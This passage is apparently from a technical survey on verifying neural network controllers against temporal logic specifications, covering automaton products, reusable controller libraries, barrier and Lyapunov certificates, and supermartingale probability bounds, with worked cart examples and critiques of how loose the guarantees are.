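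An interval model can also leave the controller some freedom. Riccardi, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization*, compute a set of policies that all satisfy the specification with at least a certain probability. Model predictive control then optimizes a separate objective, such as energy use, while the plant is running. This resembles Sun and Shoukry's controller partitions, which also allow any choice within a family already proved safe, but here the guarantee is probabilistic.

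A formula that requires the controller to remember earlier events makes the model larger, because verification then needs a product of the interval model with an automaton. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) combines automata with interval models built from sampled trajectories, for plants whose noise distribution is unknown. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) consider verification with such products intractable for plants with many state variables or for long horizons. Supermartingales can give probability bounds over unlimited time without a finite Markov model of the plant.

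## Temporal logic tasks that need memory or several networks

The controllers described so far choose the input from the plant's current state alone. That is usually enough for reach-avoid tasks, but a task such as "visit A, then B, then return to A" can require different inputs at the same state, depending on which regions the plant has already visited.

### One position, two inputs

Suppose a cart on a straight track follows x⁺ = x + u, with inputs between −1 and 1. Region A is every position at or below 0, and region B is every position at or above 2. The cart starts at 0 and must visit B and return to A within four steps. It needs two full steps in each direction, so the only successful trajectory is 0, 1, 2, 1, 0. At x = 1 the input has to be +1 on the way out and −1 on the way back. A state-feedback network gives the same output both times, so it cannot be trained to satisfy this specification.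 Sun and Shoukry point out in their 2024 paper that a single state-feedback network cannot keep track of progress through a task, so training cannot make it satisfy bounded and co-safe LTL formulas in general.

Some tasks with a fixed order don't need memory. On a ring road that passes through A and B, a robot can keep driving. Without the deadline, the cart could also manage without memory by returning through different positions than it used on the way out, such as 0, 1, 2, 1.5, 0.5, 0, and a ReLU network can produce the necessary inputs. This solution is fragile, because if a disturbance pushes the cart to 1.5 on the way out, the network turns it back before it reaches B.

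### An automaton as the memory

A deterministic finite automaton can supply the missing memory. It has finitely many states. At each step it reads which propositions are true and moves to the next state according to a fixed table. For the formula ◇(A ∧ ◇(B ∧ ◇A)), with regions A and B that do not overlap, four states are enough:

| Automaton state | Plant in A | Plant in B | Plant in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
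| s₀: nothing done yet | s₁ | s₀ | s₀ |
| s₁: visited A | s₁ | s₂ | s₁ |
| s₂: visited A, then B | s₃ | s₂ | s₂ |
| s₃: task complete | s₃ | s₃ | s₃ |

A trajectory satisfies the formula exactly when it takes the automaton to the accepting state s₃. If the cart must also avoid an obstacle until it has finished, the table needs one more state for failure. If the cart touches the obstacle while the automaton is in s₀, s₁ or s₂, the automaton moves to the failure state and stays there.

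Standard programs can translate any bounded or co-safe formula into such an automaton. No finite part of a trajectory can establish □◇A, so that formula needs an automaton for infinite sequences, such as a Büchi automaton. Even for co-safe formulas, the automaton can be much larger than the formula. If a robot has to visit ten regions in any order, the automaton must track which ones the robot has visited, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of visited regions.

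The next step is to combine the automaton with a finite model of the plant. Each state of this product is a pair, consisting of a plant cell and an automaton state. A model of the cart with the three positions 0, 1 and 2 gives 12 pairs, and the successful trajectory passes through five of them:

| Position | Automaton state | Input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | s₁ | +1 |
| 1 | s₁ | +1 |
| 2 | s₂ | −1 |
| 1 | s₂ | −1 |
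| 0 | s₃ | none needed |

Position 1 now appears in two pairs, which can have different control inputs. In the product, the task is to reach any pair that contains s₃, which needs no further memory. The policy becomes a function π(x, s) of the plant state and the automaton state, and a small program updates s as the cart moves. One network could take s as an additional input. With s equal to 1 or 2, the rule u = 3 − 2s gives the correct control input in all four rows that need one. Another option is to train several networks and use s to select which one controls the cart.

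### A library trained before the task is known

Sun and Shoukry use several networks. They assume that most of the task is unknown during training. The formula, the positions of obstacles and goals, and the initial states become available only just before the robot starts.

Training uses a nominal model f, which can be a simulator. A Gaussian process, fitted later to data from the real robot, estimates the difference between f and the robot. It gives a mean μ(x, u) and a variance σ²(x, u) at every point (x, u), with a larger variance where there are few data. The next state then has a normal distribution with mean f(x, u) + μ(x, u) and variance σ²(x, u).

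As in their earlier work, Sun and Shoukry divide the state space into cells and the permitted affine laws into controller partitions. They use reinforcement learning to train a small ReLU network for each pair of a cell and a partition. The reward penalises a quantity chosen by the designer, such as energy use, and any deviation from the law at the centre of the partition. They then project the output layer so that all the network's laws in that cell lie in the partition. These steps require no map or formula, because each network only has to behave in a known way within one cell.

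When the task arrives, the planner builds a finite Markov decision process whose states are the cells and whose actions are the controller partitions. For each cell q and partition P, it calculates the probability t(q′ | q, P) of landing in each cell q′, assuming that the plant starts at the centre of q and applies the law at the centre of P. The interval models in the previous section bounded this probability over the whole cell, while Sun and Shoukry use a single value and bound the resulting error afterwards.

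The planner then forms the product with the automaton and works backwards from the horizon H. Let Vₖ(q, s) be the highest probability of completing the task by step H, starting from cell q and automaton state s at step k. It is 1 if s is accepting. At step H it is 0 for every other s, and at earlier steps it is

Vₖ(q, s) = max over P of Σ t(q′ | q, P) Vₖ₊₁(q′, s′)

where the sum covers all cells q′, and s′ is the automaton state that follows s when the plant enters q′. The partition that achieves the maximum determines which network to use. The choice depends on the cell, the automaton state and the step, because the best action can change as the deadline approaches.

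Suppose that each move of the cart succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it where it is. At position 1 with automaton state s₂, the cart is one move from finishing, so V is 0.9 with one step left and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 with two. From the start it needs four successful moves, so the probability of completing the task is 0.656 with a horizon of four steps, 0.919 with five and 0.984 with six.

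### What the theorems guarantee

V₀ is a probability for the finite model, while the robot has continuous states and uses networks whose laws differ from those at the centres of the partitions. Sun and Shoukry's Theorem V.1 limits the difference. For every initial state x in cell q,

|Pr(the trajectory satisfies φ) − V₀(q, s)| ≤ H · Z · Δ

where Z is the number of automaton states and Δ is the largest value over all cells of

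Λη + BLη + √(m(n + 1)) · R · B · ζ

Here η is the size of a cell and ζ the size of a controller partition. Λ and B measure how strongly the distribution of the next state depends on the current state and on the input. L is the Lipschitz constant of the local networks, R is the largest norm of any state, and n and m are the numbers of state variables and inputs.

The three terms come from three approximations. Moving the starting point from x to the centre of its cell changes the distribution directly, which gives Λη. It also changes the network's output by up to Lη, which gives BLη. Replacing the network's law with the law at the centre of the partition gives the last term. The error at each step is at most ZΔ, so the total error over H steps is at most HZΔ. The probability of success is therefore at least V₀ − HZΔ, and finer grids can make HZΔ as small as desired.

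For practical grid sizes, though, the bound can be useless. One case is the running example with noise of standard deviation 0.5, the formula (|x| ≤ 4) U (|x| ≤ 0.5) and a horizon of five steps. The automaton has three states, for waiting, success and failure. B is at least 1.6 and Λ at least 1.9. With the gains and offsets of the earlier example, cells of length 1 and partitions of size 0.25 make Δ more than 4, so the bound on the error in a probability is more than 60. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would take roughly 11,000 cells and 12 million partitions, for a plant with one state variable. Sun and Shoukry do not report the bound for any of their experiments.

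Part of this looseness seems avoidable. The proof adds the same error for each of the Z automaton states, but the automaton is deterministic, so each next plant state leads to only one of them. Dropping the factor Z would reduce the requirement in the example to about 3,600 cells and 1.3 million partitions, which is still far too many.

The bound also gets worse as the noise decreases. Halving the standard deviation doubles Λ and B, because a narrow distribution changes more when its mean moves. Without noise, no finite constants exist, so the theorem does not apply. More data from the robot can therefore weaken the guarantee even as it makes the model more accurate.

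Theorem V.2 states that the planner's probability of success differs by at most HZ(Δ + Δ*) from that of the best possible controller, which need not be a network. Here Δ* has the same form as Δ but uses the largest permitted gain instead of L and doubles the last term. Sun and Shoukry omit the details of the proof. The bound presumably requires that the permitted laws can produce any input the best controller might use.

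A corollary covers a procedure that halves the cells and partitions until V₀ reaches a chosen threshold p from every initial state. The probability of success is then at least p − HZΔ. This bound can be negative, because the procedure stops once V₀ is high enough, even if HZΔ is large.

The proof assumes that each proposition is either true or false throughout a cell, so the edges of obstacles and goals have to follow the grid. Sun and Shoukry also state that the guarantee depends on the Gaussian process being correct. Their model draws an independent error at every step, whereas a real modelling error is often the same each time. If the errors in the cart's model are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.1, their sum over 25 steps has a standard deviation of 0.5. A constant error of 0.1 would move the cart by 2.5 over the same 25 steps.

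### Reusing the library

The wheeled robot in the simulations has 240 controller partitions, so a full library would require 240,000 networks even with only 1,000 cells. Training them all would take about a week at 2.6 seconds each, the average that Sun and Shoukry report for a simpler plant with 1,000 cells. They therefore train only the networks needed for some example tasks. If a new task requires a missing network, the planner copies the one with the nearest cell and partition, trains the copy briefly and projects it again, so Theorem V.1 still applies.

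They tested this on a robot that moves at 0.3 metres per second and changes its turning rate once a second. The initial library came from one workspace and contained 658 networks with six hidden units each, which took 2,368 seconds to train and project. The robot then reached the goal without a collision in the trajectories shown for six new workspaces, one of which had a very different arrangement of obstacles. In one of these workspaces, the trajectory had 35 steps and used 28 networks that were not in the library, which took 10.5 seconds to train in total, or less than 0.4 seconds each. Because at least four-fifths of the networks used were new, this is stronger evidence that small networks can be adapted quickly than that a library can be reused unchanged.

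A second shortcut reduces the number of transition probabilities. The planner trains an ordinary network to imitate an expert's trajectories, then considers only the partitions whose inputs are closest to that network's output at the centre of each cell. Sun and Shoukry say their guarantees still hold with these shortcuts. That is true of Theorem V.1, which applies to whichever networks the planner selects. Theorem V.2 assumes the planner considers every partition, so it no longer follows if the expert's behaviour excludes the best ones.

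### The robot and the comparison with meta-learning

Sun and Shoukry also tested the planner on the PiCar, the small car from their earlier experiments. They trained the planner's networks only on a simple bicycle model and used data from the real car only to fit the Gaussian process. In one test, they removed part of an obstacle after the first lap. The planner recalculated its choice of networks in 0.47 seconds, and the car took a better route on the second lap.

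The other test compared the planner with PEARL, a meta-reinforcement-learning algorithm, which trains a controller on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. In this test, PEARL summarised data from the current task in five numbers, which its control network received together with the state. The four training workspaces differed only in the position of two obstacles along one axis. In the three new workspaces, the car had to pass the obstacles on a different side, so no successful training trajectory could be gradually deformed into a successful new one without crossing an obstacle.

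With Sun and Shoukry's planner, the car reached the goal safely in all three new workspaces. With PEARL, it was safe in a training workspace after two practice trajectories, but still unsafe in the new workspaces after 100. Earlier research had found that this kind of change is difficult for meta-reinforcement learning. The comparison is also uneven, because the planner receives a map and a formula and solves a new planning problem for each task, while PEARL has to infer the task from experience. Sun and Shoukry acknowledge that the extra computation for each task weakens their claim to generalise to unseen tasks.

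Most of these tests were reach-avoid tasks, which hardly need the automaton. The exceptions were simulated patrols, where a robot had to visit two to four goals repeatedly among five obstacles. Sun and Shoukry describe these tasks as visiting the goals infinitely often, but the method handles only finite horizons, so they lengthened the horizon until the planner found a solution. Longer missions took more time to plan, but the time to build the Markov decision process did not change. In a separate test on a linear plant with added noise, they ran the controllers from 50 random starting states, and the robot reached the goal without a collision more often when the grid was finer. This result is consistent with the theorems, but it does not show how large the guaranteed probability was.

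### Joining controllers that already exist

A designer may already have a few networks, each trained to drive the plant to a particular region. In *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives*, Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros (2022) look for an order for using these networks that makes the plant satisfy a co-safe formula from every initial state, without assuming anything about how well the networks perform. The plant is linear, may change with time, and has no random disturbances.

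The method treats the automaton as a graph whose edges are the possible moves between different states. Each edge becomes a reach-avoid problem. In the cart's automaton, the edge from s₁ to s₂ requires the plant to reach B and, until then, to stay where the automaton remains in s₁. This condition also excludes any obstacle that leads to a failure state. A reachability program, here the Reach-SDP method of Hu and colleagues, encloses the plant's possible states at each step while one of the networks is in control. The edge passes if the enclosure stays in the permitted region until some step and then lies entirely inside the target.

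The last enclosure for one edge becomes the initial set for the next. The algorithm follows verified edges through the graph and backtracks when an edge fails. If it reaches the accepting state, it returns a list of networks and the number of steps to use each one. Every trajectory from the initial set then satisfies the formula. The controller can switch networks at fixed times, so a step counter is the only memory it needs while running.

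The result for an edge depends on where the plant starts, which depends on how it got there, so the algorithm makes a separate copy of an automaton state for each path that leads to it. For a task that visits ten regions in any order, the automaton has 1,024 states and about 3.6 million paths from the first state to the last. A search that finds a verified path early avoids most of them, but proving that every path fails could require checking a large share.

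Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone with six state variables and ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 30 units. In one task, the drone had to visit two regions in any order while avoiding two obstacles. The program verified that the drone reaches one region after three steps and the other after three more. In another task, reaching either region was enough, but the network for one of them was trained on 100 examples instead of 16,000. The program could not verify that network, so it checked the other network and proved that the drone reaches that network's region after six steps.

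This method needs far fewer networks than Sun and Shoukry's planner and no grid, but it can only use the behaviours that the existing networks provide. Sun and Shoukry criticise this limitation because a new formula may require training another network. Their planner can retrain small local networks for many tasks, but its grid becomes too large for plants with many state variables.

### How errors and probabilities accumulate

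Overestimates accumulate from one edge to the next. Suppose a cart's initial positions form an interval with half-width 0.3, every region it must visit has half-width 0.6, and the reachability program adds 0.05 of error to the half-width at each step. If the networks move all positions by the same amount, the real half-width stays at 0.3. After an edge of four steps, the calculated half-width is 0.5, which fits inside the region. After a second such edge it is 0.7, so the proof fails even though the cart always reaches the region.

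The networks can prevent this. If each one halves the distance to the centre of its region at every step, the calculated half-width goes from 0.3 to 0.2, 0.15 and 0.125, and approaches 0.1. Old errors then shrink as fast as new ones appear, so the proof can continue over any number of edges.

When the plant has unbounded noise, each edge has a probability of success instead of a definite result. If each edge has a lower bound on this probability, the whole path succeeds with a probability of at least the product of the bounds. For ten edges, this product is 0.904 if each bound is 0.99, and 0.599 if each is 0.95. Multiplication is valid only if each bound holds for every state where the previous edge can end. For example, a network might succeed from 95 per cent of a region and always fail from the rest. If the previous network always stops in the part where this one fails, the path has no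 chance of success, even though the average success rate for each edge is high. Supermartingale certificates can provide bounds that hold for every state in a set.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks*, avoid the loss by requiring success with probability one. They consider the lower bounds from earlier methods impractical for safety-critical systems and object that such bounds typically apply to only one initial state. In their example, a drone must deliver packages to two places on a university campus in a fixed order and avoid flying over three buildings until it has finished. It can start anywhere in a given area, and gusts of wind disturb it.

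Probability one is a realistic aim here because the disturbances have a known limit. The plant can be nonlinear and its equations unknown if a simulator is available, and a reachability program estimates the possible states from simulated trajectories. A finite number of simulations cannot by itself establish what happens under every disturbance, so the claim of probability one is only as strong as that program's guarantee. The claim also applies to the simulated system, so Wang and colleagues ran experiments with ground robots to examine effects that the simulator leaves out, such as a slippery floor.

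### When no path passes

The 2022 algorithm returns "false" if the search runs out of edges without finding a verified sequence, but a suitable one may still exist. The enclosures may be too large, as in the cart example. The algorithm also tries only the networks trained for the regions on the current edge, even though another network might first move the plant to a better starting position without changing the automaton state. It also accepts the first network that passes on an edge, even if a different one would leave the plant in a better place for later edges. Wang and colleagues show that the search is complete if the reachable sets are exact, each edge has only one network, and no network is available to move the plant without changing the automaton state. Checking more combinations would find more solutions but take longer.

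The drone experiments include such a failure. The drone had to visit one region before entering a second, but the network for the first region took it through the second. One of the calculated enclosures lay completely inside the second region, so every trajectory from the initial set breaks the rule, and a more accurate calculation would not help. A designer would have to retrain the network, change the initial set or add a network that steers around the second region. If the enclosure had only overlapped the region's edge, the overestimate could have caused the failure, and it would have been sensible to try dividing the initial set into smaller pieces first.

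## Certificate functions for unbounded time

A certificate function assigns a number to every state. If the number changes in the right way at every step, a property of whole trajectories follows, so the proof needs neither a time limit nor a finite model of the plant. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes two older forms of the idea. Control engineers use Lyapunov functions to prove that a system settles at an equilibrium, and computer scientists use ranking functions to prove that a program terminates.

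### Conditions on a single step

In the running example, the closed loop takes every state with |x| ≤ 3 to a state with |x| ≤ 2.6. The interval from −3 to 3 is therefore invariant, which proves □(|x| ≤ 4). A barrier function h represents such an invariant set as the states where h(x) ≥ 0. It is non-negative at every initial state and negative at every unsafe state, and the loop never takes a state where h is non-negative to one where it is negative. Here h(x) = 3 − |x| works, as does c − |x| for any c between 3 and 4. This makes h easier for a program to learn, because it does not have to match one particular formula.

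The "eventually" part needs a quantity that keeps falling until the state reaches the goal, and V(x) = |x| is enough. For |x| between 1 and 3, one step reduces V by 1 − 0.2|x|, which is at least 0.4. For |x| between 0.5 and 1, one step reduces it by 0.8|x|, which is also at least 0.4. V starts at no more than 3, so seven steps outside the goal would reduce it to at most 0.2, which is already within the goal. Every trajectory therefore reaches the goal within seven steps, and the slowest takes five. V is a ranking function, meaning that it is never negative and falls by at least a fixed amount at every step outside the goal.

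The ranking argument depends on the invariant, because |x| does not decrease from 5 and increases from larger values. The goal set is also invariant, since the loop maps |x| ≤ 0.5 into |x| ≤ 0.1. Together these facts prove the stronger formula ◇□(|x| ≤ 0.5).

A Lyapunov function falls by at least a fixed fraction κ at each step, so the state converges to the equilibrium. Li and colleagues check this condition with alpha-beta-CROWN, which accepts only boxes of states. The condition often fails somewhere in the box, and it only has to hold where V is below some level ρ. They therefore ask the verifier to prove, for every x in the box, that

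V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ is in the box, or V(x) ≥ ρ

With V(x) = |x|, the box from −6 to 6, κ = 0.05 and ρ = 4, the condition above holds for the running example, so every trajectory from |x| < 4 converges to zero. Verification would fail if it required V to decrease over the whole box, because |x| grows once it exceeds 5.

The same inequality shows how much disturbance the loop can tolerate. If a disturbance adds at most v to V at each step, the set where V is at most ρ remains invariant as long as v/κ ≤ ρ. With the values above, this allows disturbances of up to 0.2. A constant disturbance of exactly that size holds the state at 4, so in this case the condition cannot be loosened.

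These checks need one copy of the controller and two of the certificate, however long the system runs, whereas the solver proofs needed a copy of the controller for every step.

Control barrier functions and control Lyapunov functions, which also appear in the literature, show only that at each state some permitted input would satisfy the condition. In the running example, 4 − |x| is a control barrier function because an input of −1 takes the state from 4 to 3.8, but a network that outputs −0.5 at the same state takes it to 4.3. Abate explains that a controller can use such a function by solving an optimisation problem at each step to find a suitable input. A proof that a trained network is safe needs a certificate that holds for the inputs the network actually produces.

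### Learning a certificate and checking it

For plants with several state variables, a formula for the certificate is rarely obvious, so researchers train a second network to serve as the certificate. Training uses only a finite set of states, so a solver then checks the conditions at every state in the region. If the solver finds a state where a condition fails, the program adds it to the training data and trains the network again. The process ends when the solver proves that no such state exists. Soundness depends only on this final check, not on how the network was trained.

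Suppose the learner in the running example has seen only states between −2 and 2, and has produced the ReLU network

V(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x) − relu(x − 2) − relu(−x − 2)

This equals |x| when |x| is at most 2, and stays at 2 beyond that. Its value decreases after one step from every training state outside the goal. But the solver finds the counterexample x = 3, where the next state is 2.6 and V is 2 at both states. Once 3 and 2.6 are in the training data, the learner has to make V lower at 2.6 than at 3, so the network rises beyond 2. If it is still flat somewhere else, the solver returns another counterexample.

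Li and colleagues use gradient descent from many starting states at once to look for counterexamples before attempting a proof. They write that training on counterexamples usually needs a specially designed starting network, and that the trained network may satisfy the conditions but still be hard to verify.

The tutorial's alternative to training on counterexamples is certified training, which uses the verifier's bounds in the training objective. Because these bounds are differentiable in the network's weights, gradient descent can raise the lower bound on the quantity that must stay positive. The program keeps a list of boxes that cover the region, penalises every box whose bound is negative, and splits a box when training cannot improve it enough. For a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, this produced a model that was five times as fast to verify as one trained on counterexamples. This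 is the tutorial's only measured comparison, and the control problems it works through in code have one or two state variables, so it provides weak evidence about how either method scales.

### ReLU certificates in continuous time

In discrete time, a verifier compares V at two states and needs no derivatives. In continuous time, the closed loop is a differential equation ẋ = f(x), with the controller included in f. The usual barrier condition requires ∇h(x) · f(x) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0, so that h is not decreasing when the state is on the boundary of the safe set. The theorem behind this condition assumes that h is continuously differentiable, as does the barrier condition in Li and colleagues' tutorial. If h is a ReLU network, it does not meet this assumption, because it has no derivative where two linear regions meet.

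Some earlier verifiers set the derivative of relu(z) to 0 for inactive units and 1 for active ones. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, object that this does not make the theorem applicable. A small example shows what could go wrong. The network

h(x) = 2·relu(x) − 2·relu(−x) − relu(x + 5) + 5

equals x for every x ≥ −5, so the set it describes is x ≥ 0. Suppose a program sets the derivative of relu to 0 at zero. At x = 0 the first two terms then contribute nothing, and the program calculates a derivative of −1 for h, although the true value is 1. For the system ẋ = −1, the product is (−1)(−1) = 1, so the check passes. But the state moves from 0 to negative values immediately.

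Ren and colleagues call a linear region of h valid if the surface h = 0 passes through its interior or covers one of its faces. They prove that the set h ≥ 0 is invariant if and only if w · f(x) ≥ 0 at every point of the surface in every valid region, including points on the region's edge, where w is the gradient of h inside that region. In the small example, the regions on both sides of zero have w = 1 and w · f = −1, so the certificate correctly fails the condition.

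Where several regions meet, all their inequalities must hold. This is no stricter than requiring each inequality on its own part of the boundary, because f is continuous. At the inner corner of an L-shaped set, for example, a velocity that points into either arm keeps the state inside for a moment, even if it violates the inequality for one edge. But the points on each edge close to the corner must satisfy that edge's inequality, so by continuity the corner must satisfy both. An earlier exact method checked every combination of regions that meet at a point, up to 1,023 for ten regions. Ren and colleagues need to check fewer than ten regions.

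To find the valid regions, their algorithm picks one point where h is positive and one where it is negative, and repeatedly halves the segment between them until it locates the surface. It then moves from region to region across the faces that the surface crosses. This finds every valid region if the surface is connected. In each region, the algorithm looks for a boundary point that violates the inequality. For a linear plant, this search is a linear program. For nonlinear plants, an optimiser first looks for violations. If it finds none, an SMT solver tries to prove that none exist.

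The new method proved 17 of 24 barrier networks correct and refuted the other seven, in tests on four systems with two to six state variables. The earlier method verified five and reached no conclusion on the rest. Both programs finished 18 cases, and the new one was 1.3 to 30 times as fast in 17 of them and slightly slower in the other.

Verification time still rises steeply with dimension. For networks with one hidden layer of 32 units, the check took 1.4 times as long with three state variables as with two, and 23 times as long with four. With six, it took about 5,100 times as long as with two, even though the network had only 20 units. The systems also differ in their equations, so the increase may not be due to dimension alone. A ReLU controller would add its own linear regions to f, which could make each check harder.

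### Supermartingales

With random disturbances, even a good certificate may rise at some steps, so the condition has to apply to its expected value. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale for this purpose. Its method can train a controller and a certificate together, verify an existing controller, or adjust one that fails. The certificate is a continuous function V that satisfies four conditions for some λ > 1 and ε > 0:

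- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every initial state.
- V(x) ≥ λ at every unsafe state.
- At every state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ λ, the expected value of V at the next step is at most V(x) − ε.

The probability that the system then reaches the goal without entering an unsafe state is at least 1 − 1/λ. To prove a probability of at least p, the designer sets λ = 1/(1 − p), which is 20 for p = 0.95.

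We can see why by stopping each trajectory when it reaches the goal or when V reaches λ. Until then, the expected value of V falls by at least ε per step. It starts at 1 or less and cannot become negative, so the average number of steps before stopping is at most 1/ε. Each trajectory therefore stops eventually with probability one.

Let q be the probability that the trajectory stops because V has reached λ. The expected value of V when the trajectory stops is at least qλ, because V is never negative, and at most 1, because the expected value never rises. So q ≤ 1/λ. All other trajectories stop in the goal without entering the unsafe states, because V is at least λ in those states.

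For a numerical case, suppose the disturbance in the running example is −0.5, 0 or 0.5, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. A suitable certificate is

V(x) = e^(3(|x| − 3))

V is 1 at |x| = 3 and 20.1 at |x| = 4. From x = 4, the next state is 3.3, 3.8 or 4.3, where V is 2.5, 11.0 or 49.4. The expected value of V is then 18.5, which is 8 per cent less than 20.1, and the expected percentage fall is larger at every other state outside the goal. From any start between −3 and 3, the state therefore has at least a 95 per cent probability of coming within 0.5 of zero before |x| exceeds 4.

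A second certificate extends the result to unlimited time. Disturbances of up to 0.5 cannot move the state out of |x| ≤ 2.5, so a trajectory that has reached the goal stays safe forever. The full formula □(|x| ≤ 4) ∧ ◇(|x| ≤ 0.5) therefore holds with probability at least 95 per cent. No certificate could prove this with Gaussian noise, because the probability of staying within |x| ≤ 4 forever would be zero.

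The bound is very loose. From x = 3, the true probability of failure is about 0.01 per cent, because the state can exceed 4 only after at least seven steps with the disturbance nearly always at its maximum.

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) tightens the bound by measuring the decrease as a fraction. If the expected next value is at most γV(x) for some γ < 1, and the system cannot reach an unsafe state in fewer than N steps, then the probability of failure is at most γᴺ/λ. This holds because the value of V after t steps, divided by γᵗ, is still a supermartingale, and it is at least λ/γᴺ when a trajectory fails. In the example, γ is 0.92 and N is 7, which raises the guaranteed probability from 95.0 to 97.2 per cent.

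Žikelić and colleagues calculate N as (λ − 1)/(L·Δ), rounded down, where L is the Lipschitz constant of V and Δ is the longest distance the system can move in one step. This gives N = 0 in the example, because V is so steep near 4. They report larger gains in a table with L fixed at 5, including an increase from 99 to 99.87 per cent for λ = 100. However, their test environment is a square three units wide, where a function with that constant can rise by at most 30. A larger λ would need a steeper V, so N can never exceed the number of steps the system needs to reach an unsafe state.

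### Checking the expected decrease

A verifier can check the expected decrease on a finite grid, given bounds on how quickly both sides of the inequality can change between grid points. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of V and M that of the closed loop. Moving the state by a distance d changes V(x) by at most Ld and the expected next value by at most MLd. So if the expected decrease at a grid point exceeds (1 + M)Ld, V also decreases in expectation at every state within d of that point. With continuous noise, the verifier also needs an upper bound on the expected next value at each grid point, which it can get by dividing the noise into ranges and using the largest value of V in each.

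This can require a very fine grid. In the example, M is 1.2 and L is about 60, even if V stays at 20.1 beyond |x| = 4. The smallest expected fall in V is 0.00018, at the edge of the goal, where V is tiny. d must therefore be below 0.0000014, and the grid needs about 2.6 million points for one state variable. Using a separate Lipschitz constant for each part of the range would reduce the number of points, since V is steep only near |x| = 4.

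Logarithmic certificates, a variant from 2025, avoid much of the cost by having the network output W = ln V. The values at the initial and unsafe states then differ by ln 20 ≈ 3 instead of 19. The decrease condition becomes

ln E[e^(W(x⁺))] < W(x)

In the example, W(x) = 3|x| − 9, which a ReLU network with two hidden units computes exactly. W changes by at most 3 times the distance the state moves, and the left side of the inequality changes by at most 3.6 times that distance. The smallest gap between the two sides is 0.083, so about 280 grid points are enough.

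At the same spacing, a region of the same width in four dimensions would still need about six billion points. Adaptive grids help, but certifying a high probability still takes a lot of computation because it requires a large λ, so V or its logarithm has to rise further over the same distance.

### Chains of certificates

A program may be unable to find a single certificate for a complicated task, even if it can find one for each part. CLAPS, a method by Žikelić and colleagues, therefore divides tasks into reach-avoid problems. It accepts specifications in SPECTRL, a language for combining reach-avoid requirements in sequence or as alternatives. It translates the specification into an acyclic graph whose vertices are regions of states and whose edges are reach-avoid problems.

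For every edge it needs, CLAPS trains a network and a supermartingale, and uses binary search to find the highest probability it can prove. It multiplies these probabilities along each path and keeps the highest product for each region. If a region's highest product is below the required probability, CLAPS trains no networks for the edges that leave that region. The product is a valid bound because each supermartingale covers every state in the region where its edge starts.

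The test of CLAPS used a simulated agent that moves through nine rooms with noise at every step. The agent starts in one corner room and has to reach the opposite corner without touching a wall. A network trained for the whole task sometimes hit a wall, and the program could not find a certificate for it within the four-hour limit. CLAPS verified nine edges between rooms, with lower bounds on the probability of success between 57.7 and 75.1 per cent. The best route used three networks with bounds of 72.3, 61.5 and 74.5 per cent, which give a bound of 33.0 per cent for the whole route.

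The 33 per cent guarantee improves on the direct method, which proved nothing for this task, but it is too low for a safety-critical system. The plotted trajectories of the three networks never touched a wall, so much of the remaining 67 per cent probably comes from loose certificates. Each edge has its own loose bound, and multiplying the bounds compounds the looseness. To guarantee 95 per cent over three edges with equal bounds, each bound would have to be 98.3 per cent.

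The most obvious route, through the bottom right room, did not pass verification. A designer dividing the task by hand might have chosen it, so it helped that the algorithm could try the alternatives.

### Formulas without an end

SPECTRL cannot express some LTL formulas, such as those that require visiting a region infinitely often, because this is not a finite sequence of reach-avoid problems. A supermartingale can still prove them. In the running example with the three-valued disturbance, starting within 2.5 of zero, V(x) = |x| proves □◇(|x| ≤ 0.5). V falls by at least 0.2 in expectation at every step outside the goal and rises by at most 0.25 in expectation at every step from inside it. If a trajectory visited the goal only finitely often, the total permitted rise would be finite but the total required fall would be infinite. Since V cannot be negative, such trajectories have probability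 zero.

The system also keeps leaving the goal, because from 0.5 the disturbance can push it to 0.6. ◇□(|x| ≤ 0.5) is therefore false with probability one. The larger set |x| ≤ 0.625 contains the goal and is invariant under every disturbance, so ◇□(|x| ≤ 0.625) holds with probability one.

The same argument works for all ω-regular properties, which are those that an automaton reading infinite sequences can recognise, including every LTL formula. A deterministic Streett automaton expresses each one as a list of pairs (A, B), each meaning "if the system visits A infinitely often, it also visits B infinitely often". For example, a robot whose battery warning comes on infinitely often must return to its charger infinitely often.

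The certificate for one pair is a non-negative function of the plant state and the automaton state. In expectation, it must fall by at least ε in A but not B, may rise by a limited amount in B, and must not rise anywhere else. Abate cites the Robbins–Siegmund convergence theorem as the basis for such certificates. Roughly, by this theorem, if the permitted rises along a trajectory have a finite sum, then so do the required falls, with probability one. A trajectory that visits B only finitely often can therefore visit A only finitely often.

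These conditions prove a property with probability one from the states where they hold. A reach-avoid supermartingale can extend the result to other starting states. In the example, the state safely reaches the goal from |x| ≤ 3 with at least 95 per cent probability, then stays safe and returns to the goal infinitely often. The formula □(|x| ≤ 4) ∧ □◇(|x| ≤ 0.5) therefore holds from |x| ≤ 3 with at least 95 per cent probability.

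### When no certificate turns up

A failed search does not show that the controller is unsafe. In the earlier training example, x = 3 was a counterexample to the candidate V, but the trajectory from 3 satisfies the whole specification. Likewise, the seven networks that Ren and colleagues refuted were incorrect certificates, but the systems may still be safe. A counterexample is a useful place to start a simulation, since the trajectory may reveal a real violation. In the running example, for instance, the trajectory from x = 5.5 diverges.

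If the simulations find no violation, the network may be too small, the training may have stopped too early, or the verifier's bounds may be too loose. More computation can help with all three.

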